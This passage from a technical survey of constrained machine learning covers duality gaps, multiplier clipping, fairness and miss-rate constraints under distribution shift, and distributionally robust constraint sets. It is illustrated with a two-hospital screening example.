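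If the model class is rich enough, a single model can do the mixing. Suppose one classifier misses few patients but raises many false alarms, and another does the opposite. A third classifier could use the first one's answers on some inputs and the second one's on the rest. If no single input has positive probability, a theorem by Lyapunov guarantees that we can divide the inputs to put the third classifier at any point we choose on the straight line between the first two on the trade-off graph. The graph then cannot bow away from the origin as it did in the cosine problem, and the gap is zero if the problem is strictly feasible. An input with positive probability could prevent this, because all of it must go to one classifier or the other.

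When the losses are convex in the model's output, averaging the two classifiers' outputs has a similar effect without dividing the inputs. Both arguments apply to an ideal class of functions that an actual network only approximates, and ν measures how closely it does so.

A class that contains every such combination also contains functions of unlimited complexity, so uniform convergence fails for it. Rahimi and colleagues identify the central conflict in the theory as the one between the large class needed for a small duality gap and the small class needed for generalisation. They resolve this conflict for kernel methods, which build a function from measures of similarity to the training examples. Their full class can approximate every combination, but for n samples they search only functions whose norm, a measure of size, is below a limit such as n^(1/4). This limit grows with n, so the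 search eventually includes every function in the class, but it grows slowly enough that the sampling error still vanishes. With enough data, the method can therefore learn the optimal value without a leftover term like Mν.

This can take a lot of data. With the n^(1/4) schedule, their bound on the complexity of the searched class falls as n^(−1/4), so making the bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples.

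### From a near-optimal value to a feasible model

A small gap means that the training program can estimate the best achievable value, but it may still lack a model that achieves it. In the cosine problem, both ends of the range of x minimise the weighted sum when the multiplier is 1. One end exceeds the limit by 0.4 and the other is 0.6 below it. A mixture of the two meets the limit exactly, but a training run returns a single value of x, so it will not return the mixture.

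Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that they bound the value their algorithm has reached when it stops, but not the violation of the final model. To get a guarantee on violations, they keep all the models produced during training and draw one at random for each prediction. On average over the draws, the excess over each limit is at most that constraint's ζ plus a term inversely proportional to the number of training steps. The developers have to store every model, and two patients with identical scans may get different answers. Many of the stored models may break the limit when used alone.

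*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) examines how serious this is in practice. In one training run with several fairness constraints, after accuracy had settled, all but one of the constraints were each violated in 30–45% of the iterations, and at least one constraint was violated in 85% of them.

They then prove that a rich model class makes the problem smaller. Their theorem bounds the violation of every model that minimises the weighted sum at the optimal multipliers, not just the best of them. It assumes that all losses are convex in the model's output and that the objective is strongly convex (its curvature never falls below some positive amount). The weighted sum then has a single minimiser in the ideal class, so there are no ties like the one in the cosine problem. If the network approximates that class closely, all of its minimisers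 have nearly the same constraint values as the ideal solution. With the multipliers and other constants fixed, the bound is proportional to √ν, so halving it requires an approximation four times as close.

To test this, Elenter and colleagues trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and limited how much predictions could change with gender or race. The final model and the randomised one had similar accuracy and constraint violations. Increasing the model's capacity reduced the final model's largest violation by up to a factor of ten. This supports using the final model when the model class is rich, but the theorem doesn't account for sampling error, and a 0-or-1 miss rate doesn't satisfy its assumptions.

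Rahimi and colleagues find that, without convexity, the outcome depends on what they call the closure-realization gap. Duality fixes an average of the constraint values over several minimisers, and the gap measures how far a single minimiser's constraint values may be from that average. If the gap is zero, and a further assumption holds about how the trained models behave as data accumulate, the class is exactly PACC learnable. Otherwise a violation of up to the size of the gap may remain however much data the developers collect. The gap is zero if, for instance, the dual value changes smoothly with the multipliers at the optimum, but in the cosine problem the dual value has a kink there.

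### Separate data for the model and the multipliers

Developers routinely choose settings such as the learning rate on validation data kept out of training. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) choose the multipliers this way too. They fit the model to the training data for given multipliers, then measure the constraint violations on the validation data and adjust the multipliers accordingly.

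This approach helps because it has only about one multiplier per constraint, while a network may have millions of parameters. In the version with the fewest assumptions, the multipliers are restricted to a finite grid, and each grid point yields one model that depends on the training data alone. The validation estimates then need to be accurate only for this finite list of models, not for the whole class. With 1,000 models and 100,000 validation patients, a standard bound guarantees with 95% probability that every measured miss rate is within 0.7 percentage points of its true value. The bound is the same for thresholds and large networks, whereas the VC bound was useless at d = 10,000.

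| | Multipliers set on training data | Multipliers set on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Error in meeting the constraints depends on | training sample and complexity of the model class | validation sample and the models found in training |
| Error in the objective depends on | training sample and complexity of the model class | both |

One step now lowers a sum on the training data, and the other raises a sum on the validation data. Because these are different functions, the usual min-max analysis fails, so Cotter and colleagues use a multiplier update designed for games in which the two sides have different goals. This also lets them measure violations with the exact 0-or-1 loss while fitting the model with a smooth upper bound on it, which removes the difficulty with miss rates.

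Their guarantees still apply to a randomised model. The simplified versions they recommend for practice have no guarantee, although in their experiments the separate validation data helped the constraints hold on new examples. The method leaves fewer examples for fitting the model, and repeated adjustment can overfit the validation data too.

### Constraints at every input

With a finite sample, one can check a pointwise constraint only at the sampled inputs. The PACC definition for such constraints therefore allows violations on a small share of inputs, instead of a small excess on average. In an experiment by Chamon and Ribeiro, a network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After ordinary training, switching the gender in the input changed about 8% of the test predictions. After training with a pointwise constraint, the predictions were insensitive to gender on over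 99% of the test set.

Boero and colleagues found that uniform convergence, even for the objective, the constraint loss and the share of violations together, isn't enough to guarantee a rate at which the optimal value can be learned. The missing ingredient is a limit on the multipliers. A pointwise constraint has a multiplier λ(z) for each input-label pair z, and the Lagrangian is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_0}[\ell_0(f_\theta,z)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\lambda(z)\,\ell(f_\theta,z)],
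$$

where ℓ is the constrained loss minus its limit. Multiplying λ(z) by the probability D(z) gives the weight that the problem places on violations at z, so the multipliers reweight the data towards the inputs where the constraint is hardest to meet. At the optimum, λ*(z) is this weight divided by D(z). If a kind of input makes up 1% of the data but carries a weight of 0.2, its multiplier is 20. A very large multiplier belongs to inputs that strongly affect the solution but seldom appear in a sample.

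If no optimal multiplier exceeds γ, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

$$
|D^\star-\hat D^\star|\le 2\zeta_0+\gamma\zeta,
$$

where D* and D̂* are the dual values on the distribution and on the sample, and ζ₀ and ζ are the uniform-convergence errors of the objective and the constraint. For convex problems, solving the sampled constrained problem gives a model whose risk is within 3ζ₀ + γζ of P*. Neural networks add a term for the duality gap. If the model comes from the dual problem instead, the theory again guarantees only that some minimiser is good, not that every one is.

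A one-dimensional example shows what happens when the multipliers have no bound. The task is to minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x, where x is random between 0 and 1 and can come arbitrarily close to 0. The solution is θ = 0, with a value of 1. With a finite sample, θ only has to be at most x₁, the smallest sampled x, so the solution is θ = x₁, with a value of (1 − x₁)². This value is too low by 2x₁ − x₁².

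If x is uniform, the smallest of N samples is typically about 1/N, and the error shrinks at the same rate. Boero and colleagues contrast this with a distribution in which the probability of a sample falling below x behaves like e^(−c/x) near zero. Values close to zero are so rare that the error shrinks only like 1/log N. For example, if this probability is e^(1 − 1/x), about one sample in 8,100 falls below 0.1. For this distribution and the uniform one, the table gives the limit that the error stays within 95% of the time.

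| Samples | Uniform | Rare near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000006 | 0.14 |

A thousand times more data reduces the error a thousandfold in one case and by about half in the other, but violations are equally rare in both. With 1,000 samples, the chance that a new x falls below x₁ is at most 0.3%, again with 95% probability. The sampled solution is nearly feasible, but its value looks much better than any solution that meets the constraint everywhere could achieve, because all the constraint's weight falls on the single point x = 0, where the multiplier is infinite.

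### Clipping the multipliers

Developers can impose the missing bound by clipping, or resetting any multiplier above γ to γ. Boero and colleagues prove that this is the dual of a problem in which each input may exceed its limit by u(z), with a penalty of γ times the average excess. A penalty of this form tends to concentrate the relaxation on a few inputs and leave the rest at their original limits. It is the same penalty on the excess as in the previous section, applied to each input with coefficient γ.

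The bound 2ζ₀ + γζ then holds with probability at least 1 − 5δ and without any assumption about the original multipliers, but it applies to the relaxed problem rather than the original one. A smaller γ tightens the bound but loosens the constraint. In the example with uniform x, clipping at γ = 10 moves the solution from 0 to 1/6, so one input in six violates the original constraint. Clipping at γ = 100 reduces this to about 2% but makes the γζ term ten times larger.

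### An experiment with language-model workflows

Boero and colleagues tested both versions on FLORA-Bench, a benchmark for predicting whether a team of language-model agents will solve a programming task. The input describes the task, each agent's instructions and how information passes between the agents. The tasks came from two collections, MBPP and HumanEval, and far fewer of the training examples came from HumanEval. They minimised the average loss while requiring the loss on almost every example to stay below a limit, and repeated training with 10 random seeds.

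Without clipping, nearly all test losses were below 1.5. A loss of 1.5 here means giving the correct answer a probability of 22%, so a model can meet that level and still be wrong, but not with great confidence. The method gave HumanEval examples larger multipliers, as the theory predicts for underrepresented data.

With multipliers clipped at 1, the changes relative to ordinary training were:

| | Test loss | Test accuracy |
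|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP | +41.1% | −0.7% |

Boero and colleagues explain the large rise in loss on MBPP by noting that ordinary training uses capacity to make correct answers even more confident, which hardly affects accuracy. Giving up that extra confidence is worthwhile for someone who only needs to know whether a workflow will succeed. It may be less worthwhile for someone who uses the predicted probabilities, for example to decide which of several workflows to run first.

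## How far does a guarantee carry over to shifted data?

Every guarantee in the previous section assumes that new data come from the training distribution. Suppose hospital A's developers sampled enough patients to be confident that their threshold of 0.355 misses 5% of sick patients there. Hospital B then installs the program unchanged. The more B's sick patients differ from A's, the more of them the program could miss.

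### Three distances and the simplest bound

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If they have densities p and q, it equals half the area between the two curves:

$$
\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_E|P(E)-Q(E)|=\tfrac12\int|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz
$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For any loss ℓ between 0 and 1,

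$$
\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\int \ell(z)\,\big(q(z)-p(z)\big)\,dz\ \le\int_{q>p}\big(q(z)-p(z)\big)\,dz=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),
$$

because the integral is largest when the loss is 1 wherever q exceeds p and 0 everywhere else. A constraint that holds at level c under P therefore holds at level c + TV(P,Q) under Q, for any model and any method of training.

Sick patients' scores follow N(2,1) at A and N(1,1) at B. The two density curves cross at 1.5, so the total variation distance between them is Φ(0.5) − Φ(−0.5) = 0.383. A threshold of 0.355 misses 5% of sick patients at A, so it misses at most about 43% at B. The true figure at B is 26%. The bound is loose here because the threshold is far from the crossing point. It is exact for a threshold of 1.5, where the miss rates of 30.9% at A and 69.1% at B differ by the full distance.

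The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(q/p) over data from Q. It depends on the order of the two distributions, and it is infinite if Q gives probability to something that P rules out. Sorting patients into "missed" and "found" discards information, which can only lower the divergence. So if A misses a share a and B misses a share b,

$$
b\ln\frac{b}{a}+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,A).
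$$

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the divergence is half the squared difference between their means, which is 0.5 here. With a = 0.05, the largest b that satisfies the inequality is about 0.38. This bound is tighter than the one from total variation because it accounts for how rare misses are at A.

The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. Lowering every sick patient's score by 1 turns A's distribution into B's, so the distance is 1. If a loss changes by at most L per unit of input, its expected value changes by at most L times the distance. No such L exists for misses, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, but one can still find the distribution within distance 1 of A's that has the most misses. This is done by moving patients who are just above the threshold down to it,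 nearest first, until the average movement reaches 1.

| Distance between sick patients at A and B | Value | Highest miss rate it allows at B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.383 | 43% |
| KL divergence | 0.5 | 38% |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 78% |

These bounds require a much tighter limit at A than is necessary. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% at B, the total variation bound would require a negative limit at A, which is impossible, and the KL divergence bound would require a limit below one miss in a million. A limit of 0.4% at A is in fact enough.

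A Wasserstein bound can be more useful over short distances. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) reports a test on HELOC, a credit dataset. Each of the 10,000 runs drew 1,000 examples, trained a classifier, and computed the worst unfairness between groups within a radius of 0.01. This worst case usually exceeded the unfairness on the full dataset. Since the samples came from the same dataset, the test is more about sampling error than about shift.

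### The domain adaptation bound

To compute any of the distances above, the developers need to know which of B's patients are sick, and then they could simply measure the miss rate. Unlabelled data are easier to get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error rate of a classifier h from a class H partly in terms of such data:

$$
\varepsilon_B(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_A(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(A,B)+\lambda
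$$

The first term, ε_A(h), is the error at A, which the developers can estimate from their labelled data.

The second term is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees at A and at B. Two thresholds disagree about patients whose scores fall between them, so here the term is the largest difference between the hospitals in the share of patients in any interval of scores. Counting those patients requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues note that finite samples cannot give accurate estimates of total variation for arbitrary distributions, but can for this distance if H has finite VC dimension. With 100,000 unlabelled patients from each hospital, their allowance for sampling error is about 7 percentage points for thresholds. The restriction to H also makes the distance smaller than total variation, which covers errors on any set of inputs.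 *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls total variation over-pessimistic when the classifiers can err only on simpler sets.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors at A and B that any single classifier in H achieves. The proof compares h with the classifier that achieves this sum, h*. At B, h errs only where h* errs or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate at B exceeds their rate at A by at most the second term. At A, they disagree only where one of them errs. Combining these steps gives the bound.

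For the ordinary threshold of 1, the three terms are 15.9%, 19.1% and 48.0%, so the bound on B's error is 83%. The true error is 32.9%. Most of the excess comes from λ, because even the best common threshold, 0.79, misclassifies 16% of patients at A and 32% at B. Some errors are unavoidable because sick and healthy patients' scores overlap, and λ includes these errors as well as any disagreement between the hospitals. The total variation bound, applied to scores and labels together, gives 35%, but it requires B's labels.

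λ requires them too. That leaves developers with a bound whose first two terms they can measure and whose third they have to assume.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for that assumption. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner with labelled data from one domain and unlabelled data from the domain where it will be used. They prove that covariate shift and a small distance between the two domains' input distributions do not guarantee success, whatever the algorithm and however large the samples.

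In one example, the inputs are closely spaced points along a line. The training domain contains only odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target domain contains only even-numbered points. Any interval holds almost the same share of each, so the distance between the domains is tiny when measured with threshold classifiers, although the total variation distance is 1. The even points might all have label 0 or all have label 1. In both cases, covariate shift holds, because no point has different labels in the two domains, and the learner receives the same data. Whatever classifier it returns, the target error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. So in at least one case, the learner has at least a 50% chance of returning a classifier with a target error of 50% or more.

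The same argument applies to constraints. If label 1 means "sick", the miss rate in one case is the share of patients the model does not flag, and the false-alarm rate in the other is the share it flags. These also add up to 100%, so no learner can guarantee that both stay below 50%.

A second theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either if the distance may be large. Covariate shift therefore cannot replace a small distance or a small λ. Those two assumptions together are enough without covariate shift, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that even the most straightforward learning algorithm then works.

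Unlabelled data from the target domain are still useful. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of samples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those samples can be unlabelled target data, and no more labelled data are needed than in ordinary learning.

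### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, developers can estimate the risk at B from A's labelled data by giving each example a weight w(x), the ratio of its probability at B to its probability at A:

$$
\mathbb{E}_B[\ell(f(x),y)]=\mathbb{E}_A[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)}
$$

The probabilities at A cancel, and the label rule is the same on both sides. The identity holds for a constraint's loss as well as for the objective.

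Suppose 90% of patients at A are young and 10% are old, while B has the reverse, and nothing else differs. A model errs on 2% of young patients and 20% of old ones, so its error is 3.8% at A and 18.2% at B. If each young patient at A gets a weight of 1/9 and each old one a weight of 9, the weighted average error at A is 18.2%, which matches the error at B. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the few old patients carry most of the weight. By a standard formula for the effective sample size, 1,000 weighted patients give about as much precision as 123 unweighted ones.

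If A has no old patients, importance weighting cannot give them any weight. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the estimate for B is 2%, and the mistake can't be detected from A's labelled data. Importance weighting therefore requires that every input that can occur in the target domain can also occur in training, and that the label rule is the same in both. When some target inputs cannot occur in training, developers need another way to account for them. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a bound that measures how much overlap is missing.

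The two-hospital example violates the second condition. At a threshold of 1, weighting A's patients by their scores predicts an error of 19% at B, but the true error is 33%. The best threshold after weighting is still 1, while the best threshold for B is 0.5.

Weighting can even turn a classifier that is always right on the target data into one that is always wrong. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere, and the classifier must answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Without weighting, the best threshold is 0.7. The target domain contains only inputs above 0.9. If their label is 1, as in training, the unweighted classifier gets them all wrong and the weighted one gets them all right. If the label rule has changed and their label is 0, the results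 are reversed, even though the unlabelled target data are identical.

### Constraints that survive particular shifts

General bounds do not account for what a constraint measures, and some shifts do not affect some constraints. If B differed from A only in having more sick patients, with the same distribution of scores among them, the 5% limit would carry over to B unchanged. This is because the miss rate depends only on the sick patients' scores, not on how many sick patients there are.

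Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this for fairness constraints when the share of positive labels changes by a different amount in each group. Equalized odds requires the same true-positive and false-positive rates in every group, and it carries over unchanged. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in every group, and that share depends on how common the label is:

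$$
\text{share of positive predictions}=\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}
$$

Suppose two groups each have a share of positive labels π = 0.5, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.2. Both receive positive predictions 50% of the time. If π rises to 0.6 in one group and the rates stay fixed, that group receives positive predictions 56% of the time, and parity fails by six percentage points. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier better than chance in both groups cannot satisfy parity both before and after such a shift, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly.

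Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) turn the same formula into a bound in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. For two groups, the parity gap grows by at most the absolute change in π times |TPR − FPR|, summed over the groups. The bound is exact in the example, but if π rose to 0.6 in both groups, it would allow a gap of 12 points when the actual gap would be zero, because it ignores the direction of the changes. A more accurate classifier has a larger difference between TPR and FPR, so its parity is more sensitive to this kind of shift.

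For covariate shift, Chen and colleagues use the importance weights. If a share β of a group receives positive predictions, that share can change by at most

$$
\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Var}[w(x)]},
$$

where the variance is over the group's training inputs, and the parity gap can grow by the sum of these amounts. With β = 0.5 and weights that have a standard deviation of 0.2, each group can move by 10 points and the gap can grow by 20. The bound becomes infinite when the variance does, so it has the same weakness as importance weighting where training data are scarce.

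A limit that holds in every group still holds when the mix of groups changes. If the model misses at most 5% of the sick in each age group, it misses at most 5% in any population made up of those groups, provided nothing changes within them. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, use this idea to redefine fairness. If a model gives positive predictions to 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall share of positive predictions can range from 40% to 80%, depending on the proportions of the two groups. The width of that range, 40 percentage points, equals the demographic parity gap.

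### A theorem for transformers

Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, train transformers, the layered networks behind most language models, with a descent constraint on each layer. The expected loss of predictions made from layer l must be at most 1 − α times the loss at the layer before. Writing F′ for expected losses on shifted data, they prove that with high probability

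$$
F'_l-(1-\alpha)F'_{l-1}\le \zeta+C\tau,
$$

where ζ is the sampling error, C is a constant and τ adds up the distance between the two distributions in both directions.

The proof replaces the loss on shifted data with the loss on training data at each of the two layers. It relies mainly on the theorem's assumption that each replacement adds an error of at most C times the distance. For losses between 0 and 1 and total variation distance, this assumption is the simple bound from the start of this section, with C = 1. The proof applies to any model that meets the constraints on training data, so it gives no reason to expect a constrained model to be less sensitive to shift than another model.

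A companion theorem bounds the gap between the loss at the best layer and the lowest possible loss on shifted data. As layers are added, this gap shrinks to at most (ζ + Cτ)/α plus a term for the limits of the model class. Dividing by α = 0.1 multiplies the distance's contribution to the bound by ten.

The experiments are better evidence of robustness than the theorems. When random noise was added to the inputs of RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model, as it classified film reviews, the constrained version lost accuracy more slowly as the noise grew. The effect was weaker on a second language task. In video denoising with heavier noise than in training, constrained models did better in five of nine comparisons, about the same in three and slightly worse in one. However, added noise is a narrow kind of shift, and higher accuracy does not show that every layer still meets its constraint.

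### Constraints measured after a shift

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) provides a more natural test, using census data. The researchers trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then set a separate threshold for each racial group to achieve demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions. On data from the whole United States, this cut the gap in those rates between white and Black people from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3 and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. When they fitted a model to one state and tested it on the 49 others, accuracy and the parity gap varied widely, and a model that satisfied the constraint in its training state could violate it in other states.

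Time had much less effect. National models from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018, but their parity gaps hardly changed, and models that satisfied parity in 2014 still did so in 2018. Ding and colleagues left the reason as an open question.

In tests on similar census data, Chen and colleagues found that inputs such as race and working hours shifted much more than the income label between states, while the label shifted more than the inputs between 2014 and 2018. This may explain why a parity gap can stay constant over time while accuracy falls, since the gap depends on the model's predictions and not on the true labels. However, they also found that classifiers trained on single states could become less fair over the same years.

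They then compared their bounds with the measured changes, with groups defined by sex. For changes over time, the label-shift bound was too high but of the right order of magnitude. For changes between states, the parity bound for covariate shift was useful only for some choices of thresholds. Neither the label-shift nor the covariate-shift assumption held exactly in the data, so even the bounds that worked were not strict guarantees.

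A network can also violate a constraint on shifted data when the constraint itself hasn't changed. Sudoku's rules are the same however many digits a puzzle supplies, and a proper puzzle has one solution, so any other completed grid breaks a rule or changes a supplied digit. In *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) collect results for networks trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 supplied digits and tested on harder ones with 17 to 34. SATNet's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 3.2%. AKOrN, the best of the purely neural solvers they discuss, reached 89.5% on the harder puzzles, but only by generating 4,096 candidate solutions per puzzle and voting among them.

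These networks learned the rules from solved examples, without explicit constraints in training. Puzzles with fewer digits are usually harder as well as different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shift. NeurASP, which uses a network only to read the digits and a conventional solver to solve the puzzle, satisfied every rule for the digits it had read.

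## How can possible shifts be written into the constraint?

The previous section took a model that met its limit on the training data and worked out how badly it could do elsewhere. Developers can build the same reasoning into training by requiring the limit to hold under every distribution they consider possible:

$$
\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c
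$$

𝒬 is the shift set, which many papers call an ambiguity set or an uncertainty set. If the data distribution in use belongs to 𝒬, the limit c holds there too. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field that studies such problems. Work in this field usually minimises the worst-case loss instead of capping it, but the mathematics is the same.

A training program cannot search through infinitely many distributions. For the common shift sets, duality replaces that search with a minimization over one or two extra variables. Any values of these variables give an upper bound on the worst case, so the program only has to find values for which the bound is at most c, which it can do while adjusting θ.

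### Any large enough subgroup

Suppose future patients could be any subgroup that makes up at least a share β of the training population. No kind of patient can then become more than 1/β times as common, so 𝒬 contains every Q with q(z) ≤ p(z)/β. The worst-case expected loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst share β of cases:

$$
\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\ell-\eta)\big]\Big\}
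$$

The best η is the loss that separates the worst share β from the rest, and only examples above it affect the gradient.

Let β be one fifth. If a model misses 5% of sick patients overall, the worst fifth of sick patients contains everyone it misses, so the miss rate there is 25%. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% in any fifth, the model may miss only 1% overall. At hospital A, this stricter limit lowers the threshold from 0.355 to −0.33 and raises false alarms from 36% to 63% of healthy patients.

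Developers do not need to name or label the subgroups. The constraint covers an age group or the users of one scanner, provided the group is large enough. It also covers subgroups that will never occur as populations in practice. Because the scores of sick and healthy patients overlap, some of the missed patients at A may have nothing in common except a low score, yet the constraint treats them as a possible population.

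This set does not contain hospital B. At a score of s, B's sick patients are e^(1.5 − s) times as common as A's. That ratio grows without limit as s falls, so B's sick patients cannot be a subgroup of A's, however small the subgroup. At a threshold of −0.33, the program misses 9% of B's sick patients.

### Divergence balls

An f-divergence puts a price on reweighting instead of a cap. It is the average of f(q/p) over data from P, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives the KL divergence, and f(u) = (u − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. A divergence ball of radius r contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most r. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss over the ball is

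$$
\min_{\eta,\ \lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\eta+\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad f^*(s)=\sup_u\{su-f(u)\}.
$$

For non-negative losses, this holds if r is positive, f is continuous at 1, and every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. Here λ is the multiplier on the limit r. For the KL divergence, the expression simplifies to the minimum over λ of λr + λ ln E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], which puts exponentially more weight on large losses.

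*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that when the constraint caps how often something happens, the KL version equals an ordinary constraint with a stricter permitted frequency. In the example of the two hospitals, the smallest KL ball around A's sick patients that contains B's has a radius of 0.5. The previous section found that A must then miss fewer than one sick patient in a million. This takes a threshold of −2.78, which flags 99.7% of healthy patients, whereas developers who knew the actual shift would flag 74%.

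This happens because KL divergence penalizes extreme weights only lightly. Making a few patients w times as common adds roughly ln w to the divergence for each unit of probability they end up with. A would miss one patient in 1.2 million, and the worst distribution in the ball makes such patients 58,000 times as common. At B, they are only about 90 times as common. With the χ² divergence, the same change adds roughly w instead of ln w. The smallest χ² ball that contains B's sick patients allows A a miss rate of 0.14%, and false alarms are 84%.

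*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes how a set whose shape fits the uncertainty poorly may need a larger radius to include the true distribution. Developers then guard against many implausible distributions as well.

A KL ball centred on a sample has another weakness. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out, it excludes every distribution that gives probability to values not in the sample. With 1,000 sick patients from A, the lowest score is typically about −1.2. Any threshold below that misses nobody in the sample, so it satisfies the sampled constraint at every radius. The developers would see a false-alarm rate of about 88% and believe they had protection that actually requires a rate of 99.7%.

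### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance r of P, including those with inputs that never occurred in the sample. Its worst-case loss is

$$
\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')\big\}\Big]\Big\}.
$$

Each training example moves to the point that maximizes its loss minus λ times the distance d from where it started. Kuhn and colleagues prove this for positive r and losses that take the higher value at any jump.

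B's sick patients are at a distance of 1 from A's, but a Wasserstein ball of that radius is useless here. A ball that allows every patient to move down by 1 also allows 5% of patients to move down by 20, so the threshold has to be about −20 and the program flags everyone. Wasserstein balls are better suited to losses that change gradually with the input, because moving a few examples a long way then raises the average loss no more than moving many a little.

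Even without a shift, the radius has to allow for sampling error. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, cite an earlier result that a radius proportional to n^(−1/d) is enough for n samples in d > 2 dimensions. In ten dimensions, reducing the radius to a tenth therefore takes ten billion times as many samples. Linear models and some other structured cases need a radius of only about 1/√n. Li, Mao and colleagues add that most guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as data accumulate. Such guarantees address overfitting rather than a real shift between hospitals, which does not shrink when A collects more data.

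### Limits on how far each input moves

Developers can limit the movement of each input instead of the average. If an input x may become x + δ for any δ in a set Δ, the constraint is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]\le c.
$$

Suppose each sick patient's score may fall by up to 1. In the worst case, all of these scores fall by 1, which turns A's distribution into B's. Allowing for this set of shifts therefore gives exactly the threshold that B needs.

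| Shift set around A's sick patients | Contains B's? | Miss rate allowed at A | Threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's distribution only | no | 5% | 0.355 | 36% |
| Any fifth of A's patients | no | 1% | −0.33 | 63% |
| Each score up to 1 lower | yes | 0.4% | −0.645 | 74% |
| χ² ball, radius 1.72 | yes | 0.14% | −0.99 | 84% |
| KL ball, radius 0.5 | yes | 0.00009% | −2.78 | 99.7% |
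| Wasserstein ball, radius 1 | yes | almost 0 | −20 | 100% |

The set in the third row does best because we chose its shape knowing the shift. If a faulty scanner instead gave 6% of sick patients a score near −5 and left the other patients' scores unchanged, the Wasserstein threshold would be the only one in the table to keep misses below 5%. It is more conservative at B because it also protects against shifts like this.

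### A constraint with infinitely many conditions

For image classifiers, Δ usually contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount. Finding the worst change is a hard search, and gradient methods may fail to find it. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, avoid needing the single worst change. They assign each example a number t(x,y) and solve

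$$
\min_{\theta,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[t(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\le t(x,y)\ \text{ for almost every } x,\ y \text{ and } \delta\in\Delta.
$$

There is one condition for each possible perturbation of each example. "Semi-infinite" is the name for problems that combine finitely many variables, such as a network's parameters, with infinitely many constraints. Every condition has a multiplier, and for each example the multipliers form a probability distribution over perturbations:

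$$
\lambda(\delta\,|\,x,y)=\frac{\max\{0,\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-\mu\}}{\gamma}
$$

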